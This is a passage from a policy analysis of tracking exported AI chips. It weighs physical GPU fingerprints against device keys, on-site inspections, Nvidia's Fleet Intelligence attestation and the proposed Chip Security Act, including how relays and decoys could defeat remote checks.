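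### Possible repairs

A much shorter function would reduce both kinds of slack. If the function took 100 milliseconds, an uncertainty of 1 per cent would hide only 100 km, and a 7 per cent speed-up would hide 700 km. Faster ways to fingerprint a graphics processor do exist. Laor and Oren's LockedApart took about 53 milliseconds per fingerprint on four identical Samsung phones, but it recognised the right phone at most about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

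A shorter race is less accurate because it has fewer rounds in which the differences between chips can show up. The examiner could make up for this by sending 30 short challenges with different seeds, timing each separately and combining the answers. Enrolling 30 challenges for each daily check over five years would still take about 12 hours, since each would be about a thirtieth as long. The method would work only if a 100-millisecond race on an H200 still contains some usable information about the chip, which nobody has reported testing. Shortening the race also would not reduce some delays, such as the time the server's software takes to start a program on the GPU.

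Another option is to leave the fingerprint slow and add a separate fast ping. The ping would limit the responder's distance to a few hundred kilometres or less, and the fingerprint would identify the chip, but nothing would prove that the same chip did both. A decoy in the permitted country could answer the ping while the real chip, in China, works on the seed. If the chip must sign the ping with its device key, the check is only as secure as that key, and the reason for using a fingerprint was that the key might be extracted.

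The slow fingerprint would still have some value, because it would show that the operator can reach the chip within about three seconds whenever the server sends a request. A smuggler who sold the chip would still need the new owner to keep it connected and interrupt its work for every check.

The examiner could try to restore the link by deriving a key from the fingerprint. The server sends a seed, and the chip runs the race and turns the result into a key with a fuzzy extractor. The server then sends a ping, which the chip must sign with the new key. Signing is quick, and Rajaraman and colleagues allow about 10 microseconds for the cryptographic work in their design. Even if that time were completely uncertain, the distance estimate would be off by only 1 km.

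The weakness is that the real chip can send the key to a decoy, which takes 14.5 milliseconds over 2,900 km of fibre. To send its ping after the race but before the key arrives, the server would have to know when the race ended to within a few milliseconds. It can't know this because the run time is uncertain by 29 milliseconds.

A derived key would therefore have to stay in a part of the chip that the operator's software cannot read. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips with protected hardware of this kind, argues that a location check needs only a device that can reliably prove its identity, and that better physical protection of the identity key would make the check much more trustworthy. But a chip with such protection could also store an ordinary device key there. The derived key's remaining advantage would be that it exists only while the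 chip is running, so a thief could not extract it from a chip that is switched off. By relying on protected hardware, the examiner would lose the main practical attraction of Tee and Happel's method, which is that it runs as software on existing chips.

### Computing the answer without the chip

However accurate the timing, Tee and Happel's protocol is secure only if no decoy can work out the chip's answer by itself within the expected time. They have not shown that this is the case, and some earlier PUFs that were supposed to be unpredictable turned out to be predictable.

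A forger's answer would not need to be exact, because the server has to tolerate some noise. The time limit gives some protection, because a detailed simulation that takes a minute is no use if the reply must arrive within three seconds. A shorter function would leave less time for the simulation, but also fewer rounds to simulate.

Tee and Happel say that inside knowledge of how GPUs work would greatly help in testing the condition. Nvidia has that knowledge, and a determined government might obtain it. Failed attacks by outside researchers would therefore be weak evidence that nobody can forge the answers.

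They reply that the examiner could use many functions developed by the manufacturer, and that a cheat would be unlikely to defeat them all. Even someone who had defeated every known function would have to worry that the next check might use a new one. A calculation supports this for a decoy that has to pass repeated checks. If it could forge the answers to 90 per cent of the functions and the server chose one at random each day, it would have only about a 4 per cent chance of surviving 30 days.

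But the manufacturer would have to prepare the new functions before selling the chip, because the server can only check answers it already has on record. An examiner who invents a better function in 2028 can't use it on a chip that left the factory in 2026 without regaining trusted access to that chip. The functions might also share a weakness. If they all depend on the same differences in delay between SMs, a cheat who has measured those differences well enough could predict the answers even to an unused function.

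Rotating functions also doesn't prevent relays. A smuggler who still has a connection to the real chip could let the decoy answer the functions it can forge and forward the rest to the real chip in China. That chip would answer even a new function correctly, so the server's only evidence of the relay would be the extra travel time.

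## Fingerprints beside keys, inspections and vendor tracking

No government or company is known to track AI chips by physical fingerprints. As of December 2026, tracking relies on Nvidia's monitoring software and visits to data centres, and Congress is close to requiring some kind of check on exported chips. Fingerprinting would justify the cost of enrolling every chip only if it could detect something these methods miss.

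### How Fleet Intelligence identifies a chip

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. As Nvidia describes it, the operator installs a small program called an agent on each server. The agent collects data on temperature, power use, errors and network connections, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent's source code is public, so operators can check what it collects.

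The service establishes a GPU's identity through attestation, in which a chip proves to a distant party what it is and what firmware it is running. The agent asks the GPU for measurements, and the GPU signs them using a certificate stored on the chip. The certificate traces back to a master credential that Nvidia controls. Nvidia's attestation service then compares the measurements with official reference values, which Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls "golden" measurements, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on request.

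The reference values come with each version of the firmware, so they should be the same for every chip running that version. They can reveal altered firmware but can't distinguish one B200 from another. Only the signature is specific to one chip, so Fleet Intelligence identifies chips by their device keys and doesn't use process variation.

Attestation also works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The service monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but doesn't attest it. For Hopper chips, Nvidia has to rely on reports from the agent, which runs on a server the operator controls, and a dishonest operator could run an altered copy. The lack of attestation for Hopper may be a limit of the service rather than of the chips.

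Nvidia says the service groups servers by the site where the operator enrolled them, but does not explain how the service confirms that they are there. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses communication delays and data from the server. If so, it is at least partly ping-based verification.

Nvidia's location-tracking software was optional when the company first described it in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports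 that the records feed into BIS audits and that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China in two years. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment.

The new rule should help with a company like Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud firm whose GPU imports differ from the count at its known sites by about 50,000. If such a company let one Blackwell chip reply for two, Nvidia would see the same certificate twice. The rule would help less with a buyer that is not a neocloud, such as a trading company that names itself as the end user and ships the servers elsewhere before anyone switches them on.

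### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the bill as covering high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories. Its possible mechanisms included export certificates, regular server check-ins to verify location, and software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

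The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. A "chip security mechanism" could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The Commerce Department would choose from about four options, including ping-based verification and periodic audits at the buyer's approved site, and could satisfy the requirement with just one. Within a year of enactment, the department would have to require a mechanism for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country.

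A fingerprinting program would fit that broad definition, but the mechanism must also allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted, using techniques that are feasible when the law is enacted. An identity check that researchers have tried on 24 H200s is unlikely to meet that standard.

Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. Identifying individual chips would remove part of this advantage. A company that knows the inspection date could fill its racks with H200s borrowed from a neighbour, which an inspector could detect by identifying the chips but not by counting them. If the company instead brought back its own chips for the day, identifying them would not reveal that they had been elsewhere.

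In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It contains all three bills, and both chambers still had to vote on it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of American and Hong Kong press reports. The Act was therefore not yet law on 9 December, and the negotiators may have changed the committee's wording.

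The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Washington still allows H200s, which are a generation older, into China case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). An H200 found in Shanghai may therefore be there legally, so an investigator needs to know which H200 it is as well as where it is.

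### Supporters and critics

Supporters argue that tracking would allow more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that without location checks BIS must either restrict sales broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept that smugglers will divert many of the chips. Checks would also show the agency where to send its few investigators. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the agency's resources "extremely constrained".

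The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has called such requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia now monitors more than 100,000 GPUs with Fleet Intelligence, so that claim is hard to defend for monitoring in general. But nobody has published a test of Fleet Intelligence against a dishonest operator, so it is still reasonable to doubt that monitoring can withstand one.

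Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different objection, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. This is right, and a fingerprint would not help either. BIS is tackling remote use separately. Martin reports that its rules of November 2026 require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the rules were delaying honest, vetted customers, and that it would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped those customers get approval.

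Other critics fear that compulsory mechanisms will create new security weaknesses. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them. Nvidia was referring to switches that disable a chip remotely. A location check or a fingerprint only has to return an answer and doesn't need the ability to disable the chip.

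Fingerprinting raises its own security problem. If the examiner holds back many functions to guard against forgery, as Tee and Happel suggest, an honest operator has to run unfamiliar code on machines that hold customers' data. Publishing the code in advance, as Nvidia does with its agent, would reassure the operator but give a forger time to study it.

### CSET's criteria, applied to fingerprints

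Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET made the most systematic comparison of tracking methods. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered physical inspections, video inspections, inspections of hardware mailed in by its owner, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip remotely. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

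CSET also modelled costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Feldgoise still sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result, and says that pings have serious limitations.

CSET did not review fingerprints. The table rates them using the ordinary meaning of CSET's criteria, so those ratings are not CSET's.

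| Criterion | Remote fingerprint check | Fingerprint taken by an inspector on site |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Partly: the examiner compares the readings, but they come through the operator's machine | Yes, if the inspector controls the server during the test |
| Accurate | Good for identity among 24 chips, unknown for a fleet; no information about location | The same for identity; the inspector knows the location |
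| Secure | No: a relay works, and nobody has ruled out forgery | Better: the inspector can disconnect the network |
| Repeatable | Unknown over months or years, and each check uses up a seed | Unknown over months or years, but few seeds needed |

A remote fingerprint check therefore fails at least one criterion today. An on-site check fails none outright, but its rating depends on measuring data-centre GPUs again after a year of use, which nobody has done.

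### Compared with serial numbers and device keys

| | Serial number | Device key | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing | Already built into recent chips | Minutes to hours of GPU time per chip at enrolment |
| Forgery | Move or copy a label | Extract the key from the chip | Imitate the chip, relay to it or find a similar one |
| Privacy | Anyone who handles the chip can read it | Anyone who receives a signature can link it to the chip | Any program with full use of the GPU may be able to record it |
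| Typical failure | A missing or duplicate number | A stolen key that passes every check | The right chip sometimes fails |

The cost of a fingerprint depends mainly on how often someone will check it. Enrolling a chip for five years of daily checks would take nearly 12 hours. If an hour on an H200 is worth $3, that comes to about $35 per chip, which is small beside a price in the tens of thousands of dollars. The delay matters more, because the manufacturer would need about 590 GPU test positions running day and night to enrol 450,000 chips a year. Twenty seeds per chip would be plenty for occasional inspections. Enrolling them would take under eight minutes and cost about 40 cents, and seven test positions could handle the same output.

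Keys and fingerprints also fail in different ways. Checking a device key gives a clear result, so genuine chips almost never fail, but a decoy made with an extracted key never fails either. Nvidia could cancel a stolen key once it learned of the theft, although the genuine chip would then fail too. Theft of Nvidia's master credential would be far worse, because the thief could create valid certificates for chips that do not exist. The credential would not help the thief imitate a chip's physical behaviour, which a fingerprint measures. However, fingerprint checks give some wrong results even when nobody is cheating, and an owner can't replace a leaked fingerprint because it comes from the silicon.

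The permanence of a chip's fingerprint is also a privacy risk. Tian and colleagues, as ordinary paying customers, recognised individual Amazon circuit boards against the company's wishes. If a fingerprinting program for H200s becomes public, a cloud company's customers or competitors could use it to estimate how many GPUs the company has. Keeping the seeds secret would stop them from reproducing the official records, but they could still take fingerprints with their own seeds.

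### A second check beside a key

Even if the examiner asks for a fingerprint as well as a signature, a decoy with an extracted key can relay the seed to the real chip. The fingerprint check would catch only smugglers who can no longer reach the chip. There may be many of these, because a buyer such as a military laboratory is unlikely to keep a smuggled chip online to answer an American server. The other smugglers would have to keep a connection open for years, and investigators might find it.

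Genuine chips sometimes fail a fingerprint check, so a single mismatch should lead only to another reading or a visit. Used this way, fingerprints make an extracted key less useful without putting honest operators at much risk. The benefit depends on how often smugglers extract keys, and none of the cases described so far involved an extracted key. The smugglers in those cases used false papers, dummy servers and a hair dryer, which suggests that checking device keys widely would help more at first than adding fingerprints.

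### An inspector's test

An on-site test avoids most of the weaknesses of the remote protocol. The inspector can unplug the server from the network, start it from a trusted drive and run the fingerprinting program directly. A relay is then impossible unless someone has hidden a radio in the server, and the time limit no longer matters.

The inspector can test a random sample instead of every chip. If 5 per cent of the chips at a large site are substitutes and the test always exposes them, a random sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. At the 1.2 per cent error rate of Tee and Happel's single readings, there is about an even chance that at least one of 59 genuine chips fails its first reading, so the inspector must allow for repeats. The readings take a few minutes in total, but clearing customers' work off the servers will take much longer.

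For most inspections, a device key would do the same job with fewer errors. Dummy servers that do not run would fail any test that requires switching them on. A working H200 with a false label would sign with its own key, and the inspector would see that it was the wrong one. The fingerprint is useful if the key is missing, broken or possibly stolen, or if the inspector does not want to depend on Nvidia's certificates alone. Inspection is the closest to practical of the fingerprint's possible uses, because it needs only one comparison per chip and the inspector controls the conditions.

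### Tracing a recovered chip

Tracing a chip whose key no longer works is much harder than inspecting one, because every other chip in the registry is a possible false match. Suppose a wrong chip matches one time in 100,000. A search of a registry of 450,000 chips would then return four or five wrong chips on average, along with the right one. If investigators can use shipping records or parts left on the circuit board to limit the search to 2,000 chips, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.02.

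Even a list of five or six buyers could help investigators. Feldgoise told Tavenner that one of the main benefits of location checks is to generate leads for BIS, and a short list of buyers is the same kind of lead. If one of them has already bought through a suspicious reseller, investigators can start with that company. But a short list can't prove that any particular company diverted the chip.

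### Who would enrol the chips and keep the records

Enrolment needs a finished, working chip and someone trustworthy to supervise. Nvidia's manufacturing partners could do it during final testing, before any buyer is involved, but the chip would then move to another machine, which would change its installation variation. A server manufacturer could instead enrol the chip in the server in which it will be sold, but by then the chip has changed hands and someone could have swapped it. Enrolling each chip briefly at both points would solve both problems. The second reading should match the first, and comparing the two across thousands of chips would show how much a move disturbs the fingerprint.

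Relying on people alone to follow chips from the factory is expensive. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to send employees to watch a production run, travel with the chips and account for every sealed crate, a method that was also open to abuse.

Chips that are already abroad are harder to enrol. An inspector could visit and take a first reading, or the operator could provide one remotely, using the chip's key to prove its identity. Later checks against either reading would show only whether the chip is still the one first measured. If the operator had swapped the chip before that reading, the registry would contain the substitute's fingerprint. This problem affects many H200s, which have been on sale since 2024.

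Nvidia is the obvious candidate to hold the database because it already runs the attestation service and knows who first bought its chips, but it has a commercial interest in not discovering smuggling by its customers. BIS has the legal authority but few staff, and foreign buyers may not want an American agency to hold a list of all their chips. IAPS proposed a central chip registry without fingerprints. Adding fingerprints makes secrecy more important, because anyone who steals the stored readings can use them to impersonate the chips.

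Dividing the records could reduce both risks. Nvidia might hold the readings for half of each chip's seeds and BIS the other half, with every check using one seed from each. A corrupt employee on one side could then supply only half of the answers a decoy needs. Using two seeds per check would double the enrolment time, to about 23 hours for five years of daily checks. If the enrolment time stayed the same, checks could run only every second day. Buyers' names could be kept in a separate list, which investigators would consult only after a chip had failed several checks or been found where it should not be.

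Someone would also have to update the registry whenever a chip is resold or a repair replaces it. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act covers transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, so sellers could report the new owner when they arrange the required mechanism. When a GPU fails, Nvidia could demand it back before enrolling its replacement, so that a smuggler couldn't pass off a missing chip as a broken one.
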